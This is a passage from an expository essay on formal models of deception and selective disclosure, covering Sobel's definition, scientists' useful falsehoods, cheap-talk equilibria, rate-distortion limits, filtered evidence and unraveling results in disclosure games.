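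### Comparing the available messages

Sobel makes his comparison between available messages exact. Let θ be the true state, and let μ(·|*m*) be the probabilities the listener assigns to the states after hearing message *m*. Then *m* is deceptive if there is another message *n*, with μ(θ|*n*) greater than 0, for which

μ(·|*m*) = *p* μ(·|*n*) + (1 − *p*) ρ,

where *p* is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a set of probabilities that gives the true state 0. In other words, the speaker could have produced a better belief, and the listener instead got a mixture of that belief and pure error.

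The doctor could have said, "This drug relieves pain in 80 of 100 patients and causes a serious bleed in 5." If the patient had believed him, she would have given the true state a probability of 1. After what he actually said, she gave it 0.05. Her belief was therefore 95% wrong when he could have made it fully correct, so he deceived her.

Sobel's main result here is that if there are finitely many messages, however the listener interprets them, the speaker has a strategy that isn't deceptive. (A strategy is a choice of message for each state the speaker might find.) One such strategy is to always choose the message that gives the true state the highest probability. Since *p* is less than 1, that message could be deceptive only if another message gave the true state a higher probability, and none does. If every message gives the true state probability 0, no message can serve as *n*, so none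 is deceptive.

Sobel considers comparing the listener's new belief with her old one instead, but rejects this because it would blame speakers for beliefs they had no influence over and would sometimes leave them no way to avoid deceiving. Under his definition, nobody can deceive a listener who pays no attention. The definition also rightly treats the two mechanics differently. The mechanic who knew the fault was in the starter motor, and hoped to sell two repairs, had something better to report, while the one who knew only that it was in the starter motor or the alternator did not. The latter case goes beyond Sobel's basic model, which assumes the speaker knows the true state, but he says the model extends to speakers who report what they have observed.

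One objection is that the definition is too strict when the whole truth is available. If the listener would have believed the whole truth, then any belief short of it is a mixture of the whole truth and error. Sobel accepts that partial disclosure is deceptive whenever full disclosure is feasible. On this view, a woman who tells a stranger at a party that she lives in the north of the city deceives him, because she could have given him her address. It seems more natural to say that she kept her address private. Fallis and Lewis allow for this by distinguishing misleading people from keeping them in the dark.

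The definition can also be too lenient. Suppose the doctor has time for only one of two sentences, the one about relief or one saying that 5 in 100 patients have a serious bleed. If he mentions relief, the patient takes his silence about bleeding as good news and gives the true state a probability of 0.05. If he mentions bleeding, she draws no conclusion about relief and gives the true state a probability of 1/3. The sentence about bleeding looks far better, but it leaves open that the drug relieves pain in only 40 of 100 patients, which the sentence about relief rules out. Any mixture of error and the belief she forms from the bleeding sentence would keep some probability on a relief rate of 40, so no such mixture can produce the belief she forms from the relief sentence. So the definition doesn't count the sentence about relief as deceptive, although it took her further from the truth than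 saying nothing would have.

In cases like this the definition doesn't rank the messages. Sobel helps to explain why by considering a listener for whom exactly one act is right in each state, with more at stake in some states than in others. He proves that if a message is not deceptive, there is some set of stakes for which it would serve her better than any alternative. A patient who is desperate for pain relief and hardly worried about bleeding, for example, might well prefer to hear about relief. So to tell which message is best, the speaker sometimes needs to know what the listener will use the answer for, as well as the probabilities.

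### Honest answers and true beliefs

Suppose someone asks how many apples are on a tree that neither she nor the speaker has seen. "Somewhere between 10 and 1,000" is a reasonable guess, and the speaker would bet on it at suitable odds. But if she isn't used to hearing guesses stated as ranges, she may conclude that he has seen the tree. He could avoid that mistake by saying "I don't know", but then he wouldn't be sharing what he does know, and she may feel free to make up a worse estimate.

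He deceives her if he gives the range because he hopes to profit from her mistake. If he gives it because he can't think of a better answer, he is honest, even though the belief she forms is false. Honesty in this sense depends on the speaker's choice, while truth is judged by what the listener comes to believe. The resulting rule of thumb is to mislead the listener as little as possible and tell her as much as possible. Like Sobel's definition, it requires the best of the available answers, so having no good answer doesn't make a speaker dishonest.

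The two halves of the rule can conflict, because saying nothing often misleads the listener least but also tells her nothing. "I don't know" is the better answer if she is about to bet her savings on there being at least 10 apples, but the range is better if she is about to hire a lorry to carry a million. The speaker should also check whose interests he is serving. An employee who says "I don't know" because his boss would be furious about a wrong guess may be acting sensibly, but he is protecting himself, and his boss will have to decide without the information he has.

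Sobel's guarantee covers one speaker and one listener. He notes that with more listeners, a speaker may deceive some of them and not others, and the guarantee can then fail altogether. Suppose a leaflet can describe the risk of bleeding only as "common" or "uncommon", or leave it out, and the true rate is 5 in 100. A pharmacist has learned that "common" is used for rates like that, but a patient takes it to mean about 50 in 100. Each cell gives the reader's probabilities for rates of 1 in 1,000, 5 in 100 and 50 in 100, in that order.

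| Leaflet | Pharmacist | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| "Common" | 0.1, **0.8**, 0.1 | 0.1, **0.1**, 0.8 |
| "Uncommon" | 0.8, **0.1**, 0.1 | 0.3, **0.6**, 0.1 |
| Nothing | 1/3, **1/3**, 1/3 | 1/3, **1/3**, 1/3 |

By Sobel's definition, "common" deceives the patient, because "uncommon" would have served her better, and "uncommon" deceives the pharmacist, because "common" would have served him better. Leaving the risk out deceives both. The writer can choose the word that does the least harm, but must decide whose errors count for more. With one reader of each kind, the logarithmic scores add up to 2.53 for "common" and 2.81 for "uncommon". With a hundred patients for every pharmacist, "uncommon" is clearly the better choice.

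Printing "5 in 100" would solve the problem, since both readers would understand it. This is a good reason to want richer language, but it doesn't show that a speaker can always avoid deceiving, because a better phrase may not exist or may not fit.

### When scientists tell the public something false

Scientists who address the public often face a version of this problem, and Lepoutre argues that they may sometimes solve it by communicating falsehoods. Since no description is perfectly accurate, Lepoutre considers only cases in which scientists know that a description is inaccurate, have a more accurate one ready, and choose the less accurate one anyway. These are also the cases that are suspicious under Sobel's comparison.

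People can learn from a falsehood that leaves out distracting detail, exaggerates what matters, or makes something strange look familiar. The ozone "hole" did all three. In the 1980s scientists found that the ozone above Antarctica had become much thinner, though it hadn't disappeared. After a referee objected to the word "hole" in the title of an important paper, it was changed to "decrease". But NASA published a satellite picture that used one colour for each wide band of measurements, which made the thin region look like a gap with a sharp edge. People understood a hole in a shield at once. According to the history that Lepoutre follows, the image played a key part in teaching the public about a real danger.

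Another example is a panel of climate scientists who disagree about how far the sea will rise. Most of their estimates are close to one figure, and the one member with a very different estimate agrees to let the panel present that figure as its position. The panel may say nothing literally false, but it suggests more agreement than there is. Lepoutre thinks this can help people who wrongly take disagreement as a sign of bad science.

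Lepoutre says that this often does deceive people. If the public grasps the danger only by believing in a literal hole, then the scientists intend to cause a belief they know to be false. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen denies that this is deception, arguing that the scientists ultimately aim to give people true beliefs. Lepoutre replies that they still use a false belief as the means, which seems right. His reply would not apply if the scientists expected nobody to take the words literally.

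So the defence has to be that the deception is worth it. Lepoutre defends only falsehoods whose benefits to understanding outweigh their harms, and says they are most likely to be necessary when the subject is complex and urgent, the public knows little about it, and influential media are spreading confusion. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that when scientists say "the ozone is badly thinned", people think the probability of a serious danger is 0.4 and are sure that there is no literal hole. When scientists say "there is a hole", people raise the probability of danger to 0.9 but lower the probability that there is no literal hole to 0.2. On the logarithmic rule, the word "hole" improves their score by 0.81 on the danger and worsens it by 1.61 on the shape, so it raises their overall score only if the danger matters at least about twice as much as the shape.

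It surely matters that much, and probably far more. Lepoutre makes a similar judgement by asking how much a truth helps to explain and how much it bears on what the audience values. Thinning explains the higher risk of skin cancer whether or not there is a sharp edge. According to Lepoutre, a scientist who gives the danger extra weight because people care about their own health is informing them, while one who does so to promote their own goals has become an advocate.

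Critics object that deception undermines people's control over their own beliefs. Lepoutre concedes part of this, because a falsehood presented as true bypasses the audience's judgement. But someone who understands the danger better because of a falsehood can act on that understanding in whatever way suits her own aims. Not every well-meant falsehood helps people in this way. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Anthony Fauci, a senior US health official, played down how well masks worked, partly to save them for health workers. That may have served public health, but it made it harder for people to choose the right way to protect themselves.

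The stronger objection is about trust. Hostile media can make a falsehood seem necessary, but they also make it likely that someone will expose it, and then people may stop believing the scientists about everything else. Lepoutre answers that people may forgive a deception that was meant to inform them, as they forgive a friend who deceived them about a surprise party, and that honest talk of disagreement can damage trust too. Both answers depend on how people would react, and Lepoutre acknowledges that the existing evidence doesn't separate educational falsehoods from other kinds, or hostile settings from friendly ones. Until it does, a scientist who can say "this is a simplification" and still get the point across has a strong reason to say it, because she keeps most of the benefit without telling a falsehood that could be exposed.

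### Penalties for lying and for deceiving

If speakers can choose better messages, we can ask what would encourage them to do so. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) models a speaker who faces one penalty for departing from the literal truth and another for leaving the listener with a wrong belief. The two penalties have opposing effects.

One of their illustrations is a job application. An applicant has some ability, *s*. The accepted way of describing it is through grades, degrees and past jobs, and these are an imperfect guide, so the literally truthful report isn't *s* but *s* + *x*, where *x* is a matter of luck. She sends a report *r*, and the employer forms an estimate, *P*, of her ability. In the simplest case, where she knows her own ability exactly, she chooses *r* to maximise

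*P* − (*c*/2)(*r* − *s* − *x*)² − (*e*/2)(*P* − *s*)².

The first term represents her desire for the employer to think well of her. The second is the penalty for lying, which grows as her report moves further from her credentials. The third is the penalty for deceiving, which grows as the employer's estimate moves further from her real ability. The employer knows all this and allows for it.

A penalty for lying keeps the speaker's claims close to her credentials, so they reflect her luck as well as her ability. A penalty for deceiving gives her a reason to correct for the luck. She claims less than her grades suggest if they overstate her ability, and more if they understate it. The table shows four cases in which ability and luck each have a variance of 1 and luck averages 0.

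| Lying penalty *c* | Deception penalty *e* | Share of luck passed on | Average exaggeration | Employer's remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 99 | 0.0001 |

The last column gives the variance of ability that remains after the employer reads the report. Without the report it would be 1. Raising the lying penalty from 1 to 4 makes applicants exaggerate less, but the employer also learns less. Raising the deception penalty makes them exaggerate more, yet the employer learns more, because everyone exaggerates by the same predictable amount and he can subtract it.

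In the bottom row, the employer learns almost everything from reports that are far from true. Bertomeu and Cheynel show that as the lying penalty shrinks towards zero, the report becomes fully revealing, but the exaggeration and the burden on the applicant grow without limit. If the penalty is exactly zero, the report no longer depends on her credentials, so the employer learns nothing from it. These results cover only reports and estimates that follow straight-line rules, and whether other kinds would do better is an open question.

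An employer who wants to learn nearly everything while keeping the burden on applicants bearable does best with a very high penalty for deceiving and a moderate one for lying. The best penalty for lying is lower when credentials are a worse guide. Bertomeu and Cheynel also consider an extra penalty that is heaviest on reports that are both untrue and misleading, and that softens the punishment for untrue reports that mislead nobody. With the right balance, the employer can learn nearly everything while the applicant's expected penalties fall almost to zero.

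In this model, an applicant whose credentials don't match her ability has to either say something literally untrue or leave the employer with a wrong belief. She can avoid deceiving him, but only by lying, at least if a lie is any departure from what the accepted language prescribes. He also has to expect the lie, as he would expect exaggeration in a letter of recommendation. In the third row of the table, an employer who took reports literally would overrate the average applicant by 0.81 standard deviations of ability.

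## How much distortion a short message forces

The job applicant could make her report as exact as she liked, but many speakers have to fit what they know into a few words, one number or a single lamp on a hill. Some error is then certain, whatever they say. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, lets us calculate how much error is unavoidable.

### The least information that will do

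Suppose three mountain passes lead to the next valley and snow has closed two of them. Each pass is equally likely to be the open one. A lookout can see which pass is open, but the travellers below can't, and they have to pick one. Their loss is 1 if they pick a closed pass and 0 if they pick the open one. The distortion is their average loss.

Rate-distortion theory starts from two things: how likely each state is, and how bad each act would be in each state. For any average loss *D* that the travellers are willing to put up with, it gives the least information that must pass from the state to their choice. The unit is the bit, and the measure builds on Skyrms's figure for how far a signal raises the probability of a state. Take that figure for the true state *S*, with the travellers' act *A* in place of the signal, and average it over all the cases:

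*I*(*S*; *A*) = average of [log₂ P(*S* given *A*) − log₂ P(*S*)].

The rate-distortion function *R*(*D*) is the smallest value of *I*(*S*; *A*) that keeps the average loss at or below *D*. Martínez recommends it to philosophers because it can be calculated without knowing what the signals are, whereas Skyrms's measure applies only after the sender and receiver have settled on their strategies.

Martínez works through a game with the same structure as the three passes. To be right every time, the travellers' choice has to raise the probability of the true state from 1/3 to 1, which takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the lookout sends nothing, they can do no better than always try the same pass, and they go wrong two times in three. For the cases in between, Davis, in *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"*, imagines players with trembling hands, who get the right act with probability 1 −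 *p* and each wrong act with probability *p*/2. The distortion is then *p*, and the information that gets through is

log₂ 3 − *p* log₂(2/*p*) − (1 − *p*) log₂(1/(1 − *p*)).

In this game no other arrangement manages the same distortion with less, so the formula gives *R*(*D*) when *D* = *p*.

| How often the travellers go wrong | Least information, in bits |
|---|---|
| Never | 1.58 |
| 1 time in 100 | 1.49 |
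| 1 time in 10 | 1.02 |
| 1 time in 3 | 0.33 |
| 2 times in 3 | 0 |

The last few errors take the most information to remove. Cutting the error rate from one in ten to zero takes more than half a bit, while a third of a bit is enough to halve the error rate of travellers who know nothing.

### One lamp and three passes

The figures in the table are hard to reach because they assume that the lookout can save up news about many days and encode it together. Travellers who want to cross today can't wait for that. Suppose the lookout has one lamp, either lit or dark. With two signals, travellers can make at most two different choices, so they will choose wrongly in at least one of the three states, and therefore at least one time in three. For example, the lookout could light the lamp when pass 1 is open and leave it dark when pass 2 or pass 3 is, and travellers who see no light could try pass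 2.

A lamp carries up to one bit, and with one bit per day the theoretical limit is about one error in ten. Encoding two days at once gets slightly closer to it. There are nine combinations of open passes over two days, and two lamps give four signals. If the signals stand for 1-1, 2-2, 3-3 and 1-2, and the lookout sends the one that best matches the truth, four combinations come through exactly and the other five with one mistake each. That is 5 mistakes in 18 choices, or 28%, compared with 33% when each day is encoded separately. Longer batches can bring the error rate arbitrarily close to the limit, but the travellers have to wait longer for the message.

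With only one lamp, travellers must sometimes guess wrong, but they need not believe anything false. A traveller who knows the code and sees a dark hill gives probability 1/2 to pass 2 and 1/2 to pass 3, as she should. Over the three states, her average logarithmic score improves from 1.10 to 0.46. The dark lamp still counts as misleading under Skyrms's test, because it raises the probability she gives to a closed pass, but no other use of one lamp would let her guess right more often.

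### Quantities in bands

With three passes, a second lamp removes the error completely. A quantity that can take any value on a scale is different. Suppose a value lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the speaker can report only which of *k* equal bands contains it. The listener's best guess is the middle of the band. Each band is 1/*k* wide, so the guess is off by at most 1/(2*k*). The error *e* is equally likely to be anywhere from −1/(2*k*) to 1/(2*k*), and the average of its square is

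*k* ∫ *e*² d*e* = 1/(12*k*²),

with the integral running over that range.

| Number of bands | Largest error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.0093 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.00083 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.0000083 |

Unequal bands produce a larger mean squared error than equal ones. Each band contributes error in proportion to the cube of its width, so if the bands start out equal, widening one adds more error than narrowing another by the same amount removes.

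Each extra bit doubles the number of bands, which halves the largest error and cuts the mean squared error to a quarter. No finite number of bands brings either to zero, because the exact value may have endless decimals. So for a continuous quantity, the premise that a finite message leaves some truth out is strictly correct, but fairly harmless, because the speaker can make the gap as small as the listener wants. If a doctor tells a patient only that her chance of relief is low, medium or high, the patient's guess at the exact chance may be 17 percentage points out. With a whole-number percentage, it is at most half a point out.

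### Two people with different losses

So far only the listener's losses have counted. In 1972 the engineer Richard Blahut asked how much information would satisfy two users who need the same data for different purposes. Martínez applies this idea to a signal's sender and receiver. Each has a separate measure of loss, and the function becomes *R*(*D*_S, *D*_R), the least information that keeps the sender's average loss at or below *D*_S and the receiver's at or below *D*_R.

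His main example is the version of Skyrms's game in which a female signals whether she is land-dwelling, amphibious or aquatic and a male then chooses where to mate. He converts a payoff into a loss by subtracting it from the best payoff and dividing the result by the difference between the best and worst payoffs. Payoffs in this game run from 0 to 10, so a payoff of 8 is a loss of 0.2.

| Arrangement | Female's average loss | Male's average loss | Information, in bits |
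|---|---|---|---|
| No signals; he always goes to the water | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Her favourite | 0 | 0.133 | 0.92 |
| His favourite | 0.533 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Halfway between | 0.267 | 0.067 | 0.74 |

In the arrangement the females prefer, land-dwelling and amphibious females share a signal, and the male responds to it by going to the beach. In the arrangement the males prefer, amphibious and aquatic females share a signal, and he responds to it by going to the water. Both arrangements transmit the same amount of information, and Martínez points out that no combination of losses in this game requires more. The first arrangement therefore gives the male as much information as he could use, but he can still object that it blurs the distinction he cares about and keeps one he doesn't need.

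Any compromise between the two favourite arrangements lies on a straight line between them, and moving along the line helps one side only by hurting the other. The halfway point is the 70–30 arrangement that Martínez thinks a fair-minded team could have chosen, although Skyrms's account classes some of its signals as deceptive. Skyrms's account also classes some signals as deceptive at the point where both sides lose 0.107 and at the point closest to no loss for either. Martínez concludes that nobody should call a signal manipulative without looking at the whole code it belongs to. He adds that the male also has power, because he can refuse to go to the beach. If the females manipulate the males in one favourite arrangement, then the males manipulate the females in the other.

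Martínez even thinks that the females' favourite is close to fair, since the male does only 2.5% worse there than at the point nearest to no loss. He seems to have misplaced that point slightly. It should be at losses of 0.031 and 0.125, which means the male does about 6% worse at the females' favourite, not 2.5%, though this hardly affects the argument.

A bigger problem is that a fair outcome doesn't require misleading signals. As Martínez says, any arrangement in this framework can also come from a sender who reveals everything and a receiver who does the mixing. If every female signals her true type, the male can toss a coin between the beach and the place he likes best when she is land-dwelling or amphibious, and always go to the water when she is aquatic. The average losses are again 0.267 and 0.067, so the halfway outcome is just as fair. No female gains by lying, because a land-dwelling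 one gets 6 on average if she tells the truth and 5 if she passes herself off as amphibious.

The honest version depends on the male keeping a promise, since he would do better to go to the water as soon as he learns that a female is amphibious. In the misleading version he follows her signals willingly. When he gets "beach", he thinks there is a 0.7 chance that she lives on land and a 0.3 chance that she is amphibious, so the beach brings him 8 on average, dry land 7 and the water 3. His ignorance does the work that trust would otherwise have to do, which is a reason to think the word "manipulation" may fit after all. (The females would have to keep a promise in that version, because a land-dwelling one gets 2 when she signals "dry land" and would get 10 from "beach".)

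### Can a single signal be deceptive?

Davis accepts much of this account. A sender and a receiver who share a code but no accepted meanings cannot tell a statement from a command. He imagines a public health agency that advises people not to buy masks during a shortage, so that doctors can have them. If signals are only a channel from states of the world to people's actions, the agency has used the channel well, and there is no basis for calling it dishonest.

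Davis still thinks, unlike Martínez, that a single word in a code can be deceptive. People choose the boundaries of what a word covers, and they can do so to reflect what matters for decisions or to steer other people's decisions. Davis wants to keep distinguishing between the two. He doesn't offer a way to measure the difference, and the halfway arrangement suggests that measuring it would be hard, since the females' signals there do some of each.

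One reader of Davis's post objected that the agency would lose credibility and have less influence the next time it spoke, so its advice looks good only in a model with a single round. Another replied that we can call a signal deceptive by comparing it with how most speakers use it. If most people use a word to describe things, listeners do well to take it as a description, and someone who uses it to manipulate them stands out because relying on the word stops working. This reply applies only where there is already a common usage. The mating game starts without one, since its signals get their meaning entirely from the players' strategies.

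*Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2023) defines deception differently, as a trait whose function is to make the receiver represent something false, and which works by partly copying something else. Hiding a truth isn't enough. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike, so a bird can't tell which one it sees, but both taste bad, so their appearance doesn't make the bird represent anything false. By the same reasoning, the dark lamp isn't deceptive if it means "pass 2 or pass 3", and neither is the signal that land-dwelling and amphibious females share.

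But someone could defend the predatory firefly in the same way, by saying that her flash means "a mate or a predator". Artiga and Paternotte reply that an acceptable theory of content must rule out this reading. That may be right, but then the verdict depends on what a signal means, which no calculation of bits or losses can settle.

### When the listener has reason to doubt the speaker

A second lamp would solve the lookout's problem, but extra words don't help a speaker whose listener expects exaggeration. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a speaker who knows a value and a listener who chooses an action that affects them both. They found that in equilibrium, when neither can do better by changing strategy alone, the speaker in effect reports only which range the value lies in, however many words are available.

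In the leading example of *Cheap Talk* (Sobel 2007), every value *t* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The listener wants the act to equal *t*, the speaker wants it to equal *t* + *b*, and each one's loss is the square of the distance between the act and what they want. Suppose a bridge needs a share *t* of a maintenance budget. The finance director wants to grant exactly that share, but the engineer wants the bridge to get five percentage points more, so *b* = 1/20.

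If the director believed exact figures, an engineer whose bridge needed 30% would ask for 35%. He would learn to subtract 5 points, engineers would then add 10, and eventually he could not tell from a figure what a bridge needed. Having engineers report one of three equal bands would fail too. The director would grant the midpoint of the reported band, which is 17%, 50% or 83%. An engineer whose bridge needed 32% would want 37%, which is closer to 50% than to 17%, so she would report the middle band instead of the lowest.

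For a cut between two bands to hold, an engineer exactly at the cut must not mind which band she reports. Call the cut *c*, the width of the band below it *u* and the width of the band above it *v*. The director grants the middle of whichever band he hears, so the two grants are *c* − *u*/2 and *c* + *v*/2. The engineer wants *c* + *b*, and she is indifferent only if this is midway between them:

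*c* + *b* = *c* + (*v* − *u*)/4, so *v* = *u* + 4*b*.

Each band must therefore be 4*b* (here 3/15) wider than the one below it. Three bands with widths of 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15 fill the scale, with cuts at 2/15 and 7/15. A fourth band can't fit, because the upper three would have to be wider than the lowest by 3/15, 6/15 and 9/15, and those differences alone add up to more than 1.

| Why there are only three bands | Bands | Largest error | Mean squared error |
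|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker has three words | 0–33%, 33–67%, 67–100% | 0.167 | 0.0093 |
| The speaker wants 5 points more | 0–13%, 13–47%, 47–100% | 0.267 | 0.0159 |

The conflict reduces credibility most at the top of the scale. An engineer who wants more money is believable when she says her bridge needs little, but much less believable when she says it needs a lot.

Three is the maximum number of bands, but the general theorem in Columbia University lecture slides also allows equilibria with any smaller number, down to a single band, from which the director learns nothing. A smaller bias allows finer reports, with up to seven bands when *b* = 1/100 but only one when *b* is 1/4 or more. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, every equilibrium gives both the same payoff as meaningless babble, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*.

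This hurts the engineer as well. Her average loss is 0.0184, and it would be 0.0025 if the director knew the truth and granted what each bridge needed. She would gladly promise in advance to give exact figures, but the director knows she would be tempted to add a little when the time came.

None of this requires her to say anything false. Sobel shows that true reports, such as "It needs between 13% and 47%", can produce every equilibrium outcome of this model. Such a report is incomplete, but it need not be deceptive by his definition, which compares a message with the others the speaker could have sent. If the director takes anything she might say as one of the three bands, she cannot give him a more accurate belief.

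That verdict can depend on messages nobody sends. Suppose the director would believe an engineer who said "It needs nothing", though no engineer ever says it. An engineer whose bridge needs nothing still prefers to say "under 13%", because she wants 5% and the resulting grant of 6.7% is closer to that than zero is. Every bridge gets the same grant as before, but she now deceives him, because she could have told him the whole truth and been believed.

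An engineer who would never exaggerate is no better off if the director can't tell her from colleagues who do. One reader of Davis's post says that a listener in such a mixed group can put up with being misled, trust everyone less and lose much of what the honest speakers tell him, or take the trouble to find out who is honest. An independent inspection of the bridge would help in each case, but a richer vocabulary would not.

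### How much of the error is unavoidable

The limits in rate-distortion theory depend on what counts as a loss. Identifying which of the three types a female belongs to takes 1.58 bits, but the male needs only 0.92 to choose perfectly, because he should go to the water for both amphibious and aquatic females. If every detail of the world counts, no finite message is free of error, and the claim that every message misleads about something seems correct. But a very short message may be enough if only the listener's decision counts. A patient deciding whether to take a drug could need only a single bit, "take it" or "don't", provided the doctor knew exactly how she weighed pain against bleeding. Few doctors know that, and a doctor who sends only that bit has more or less made the decision for her.

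The limits also help separate the errors a speaker had to cause from the ones he could have avoided. The lookout with one lamp can't get the travellers' errors below one in three. The doctor who praised the drug had time to mention the bleed, so he can't blame the patient's mistake on the length of his message.

A speaker who causes no more error than he must may still choose the errors that serve his own interests. With one lamp, the travellers go wrong one time in three, whichever two passes share a signal. Suppose the lookout's brother keeps an inn on the road to pass 2, and the lookout leaves the lamp unlit for both pass 2 and pass 3 because he knows that travellers who see a dark hill try pass 2 first. On half of those days pass 2 is closed, and they spend the night at the inn. An honest lookout might have used the same code and caused just as many errors.

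## How true statements mislead through selection and proportion

The lookout had only two signals to choose between, but most speakers have far more true things to say than time to say them. By choosing carefully among them, a speaker can greatly change what a listener believes without saying anything false.

### Ten heads

Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads 75% of the time, and a listener thinks the two equally likely. Someone flips it 20 times, gets 10 heads and 10 tails, and tells her only about the heads.

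A head is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 times as likely from the weighted coin as from the fair one. If the listener thinks the coin was flipped only ten times and landed heads every time, her odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, that it is weighted. But a tail is half as likely from the weighted coin (0.25/0.5), so the full record of ten heads and ten tails gives odds of 1.5¹⁰ × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.056, which is about 18 to 1 that the coin is fair.

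She was wrong about how the ten heads came to be reported to her, though her arithmetic was correct and every flip she heard about really happened.

| What the listener knows or assumes | Her odds |
|---|---|
| Ten heads, and she assumes there were no other flips | 58 to 1 for weighted |
| Ten heads from 20 flips, and she assumes the speaker picked ten flips at random | 58 to 1 for weighted |
| The speaker reports every head and no tails, but she has no idea how many flips there were | 1.5 to 1 for fair |
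| The speaker reports every head and no tails, and there were 20 flips | 18 to 1 for fair |

(In the third row, every number of flips from 10 to 1,000 is assumed to be equally likely beforehand.) Ten heads are about what you would expect from 20 flips of a fair coin or 13 flips of a weighted one, so she learns almost nothing from them without knowing the number of flips. But even knowing that number doesn't help her if she is wrong about how the speaker chose which flips to report.

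### Working out the speaker's rule

GreaterWrong's *Filtered Evidence* defines the term as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. In the best-known discussion, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a clever arguer whose job is to sell you a box that may contain a diamond. The law forbids him to say anything false, but he can leave out whatever he likes. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which boxes with diamonds are more likely to have. If you update only on the facts he gives you, he can make you believe whatever he wants, provided there are enough signs to choose from.

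Yudkowsky's answer is that a listener should update on the fact that this speaker chose to say this sentence, as well as on the sentence itself. He illustrates this with the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for the one with money behind it. She picks door 1, and the host opens door 2 to reveal an empty room. Whether she should switch to door 3 depends on the host's rule:

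- If he always opens another door with nothing behind it, the money is behind door 3 with probability 2/3, and she should switch.
- If he always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely.
- If he opens a door only when the contestant has picked the money, she should stay where she is.

The same is true of reports about coins. In Yudkowsky's example, a coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and someone who has flipped it ten times says that flips 4, 6 and 9 were heads. Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, calculates how likely a listener who began at 50:50 should now think it is that the coin favours heads. If the speaker had decided in advance to report how those three flips landed, the probability rises to 0.89. If the speaker reports all the heads and only the heads, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the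 probability falls to 0.06. If the speaker names exactly three heads whenever there are at least three, the probability is 0.59, since even a coin that favours tails produces at least three heads in ten flips about 70% of the time.

A listener who knows how a speaker selects facts can't be misled by the selection, but one who mistakes a biased speaker for an impartial one can be led to believe almost anything. Davis describes a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. In 10,000 flips it will produce about 100 tails, and a speaker who lists only those gives many true reports suggesting that the coin favours tails.

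Listeners can sometimes catch a selective speaker by comparing different people's reports. If only one person in a town underreports tails, hers will differ from everyone else's. Davis worries more about cases where everyone leaves out the same things for the same reasons, because then listeners have no differing reports to compare.

A listener can also learn from when a speaker stops. Suppose a box is equally likely to hold a diamond or be empty. It has one, two or three favourable signs, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 if it holds a diamond and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 if it is empty. The arguer lists every sign. When he mentions a second one, the listener's probability for a diamond rises from 0.5 to 0.69, because there might be a third. If he then says "so you should buy it", it drops back to 0.5. If he had stopped after one sign, it would have dropped to 0.14, although that sign was supposed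 to count in the box's favour. In a comment on his own essay, Yudkowsky describes this pattern of belief climbing while the arguer talks and falling sharply when he finishes. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* reaches a similar result with a statistical model. Listeners who expect a speaker's best argument and hear a feeble one may reasonably move away from his conclusion.

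This doesn't justify ignoring arguments one dislikes just because an interested party selected them. Yudkowsky points out that someone who cares enough about a dispute to be annoyed probably already knows the best arguments for her own side. She has no reason to think her opponent is hiding good new evidence for her view, so the blue stamp still counts as evidence. Someone hearing one side of an unfamiliar question should be much more careful. Courts deal with this by hearing two opposed advocates, so that for any given fact, one of them has a motive to bring it up. Yudkowsky thinks this works almost as well as an honest inquiry when there are only two boxes, but less well for questions with many sides.

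### When silence should give bad news away

Economists have shown that under some conditions, selectively disclosing true facts fails to mislead. The central result comes from Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*.

Suppose a seller knows the quality of her product, which is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. She can prove the number to a buyer or say nothing, but she can't give a false one, and she wants the buyer's estimate to be as high as possible. If all sellers kept quiet, buyers would estimate 3, the average. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better to show their numbers. The average among the remaining sellers is then 2, so those with a 3 show theirs too. That lowers the average to 1.5, so sellers with a 2 do the same. Only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain, so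 a buyer who hears nothing knows that the number is 1, even if no rule requires sellers to disclose it.

The argument needs quite a lot to be true:

- The seller knows the number, and the buyer knows that she does.
- Proving the number costs nothing.
- The seller can't get away with a false number.
- The buyer knows which way the seller wants to push the estimate.
- The buyer notices the silence and reasons correctly about it, and the seller expects this.

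The process stops if some sellers don't know the quality of their own product. Suppose half of all sellers have never had their product tested, and the buyer can't tell which. Sellers who know they have a 1 or a 2 can then stay silent and pass as untested. The average quality among silent sellers is (0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) / 0.7, or about 2.6, so a seller with a 3 still discloses it, but one with a 2 does better by saying nothing. The buyer's estimate for silent sellers is right on average, but too high for every product whose seller is hiding a 1 or a 2.

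What a listener infers from silence depends on what she thinks the speaker is trying to do. The patient took her doctor's silence about bleeding as a sign that the risk was low because she assumed he was trying to help, whereas a buyer in this model takes silence as a sign of the worst because she assumes the seller is trying to sell. Each inference is sensible if the assumption behind it is right. A speaker gains the most from leaving things out when he is trying to sell but the listener believes he is trying to help.

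Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory in a laboratory. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or withhold it. A second player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for an accurate guess, and the first player earned more for a high one.

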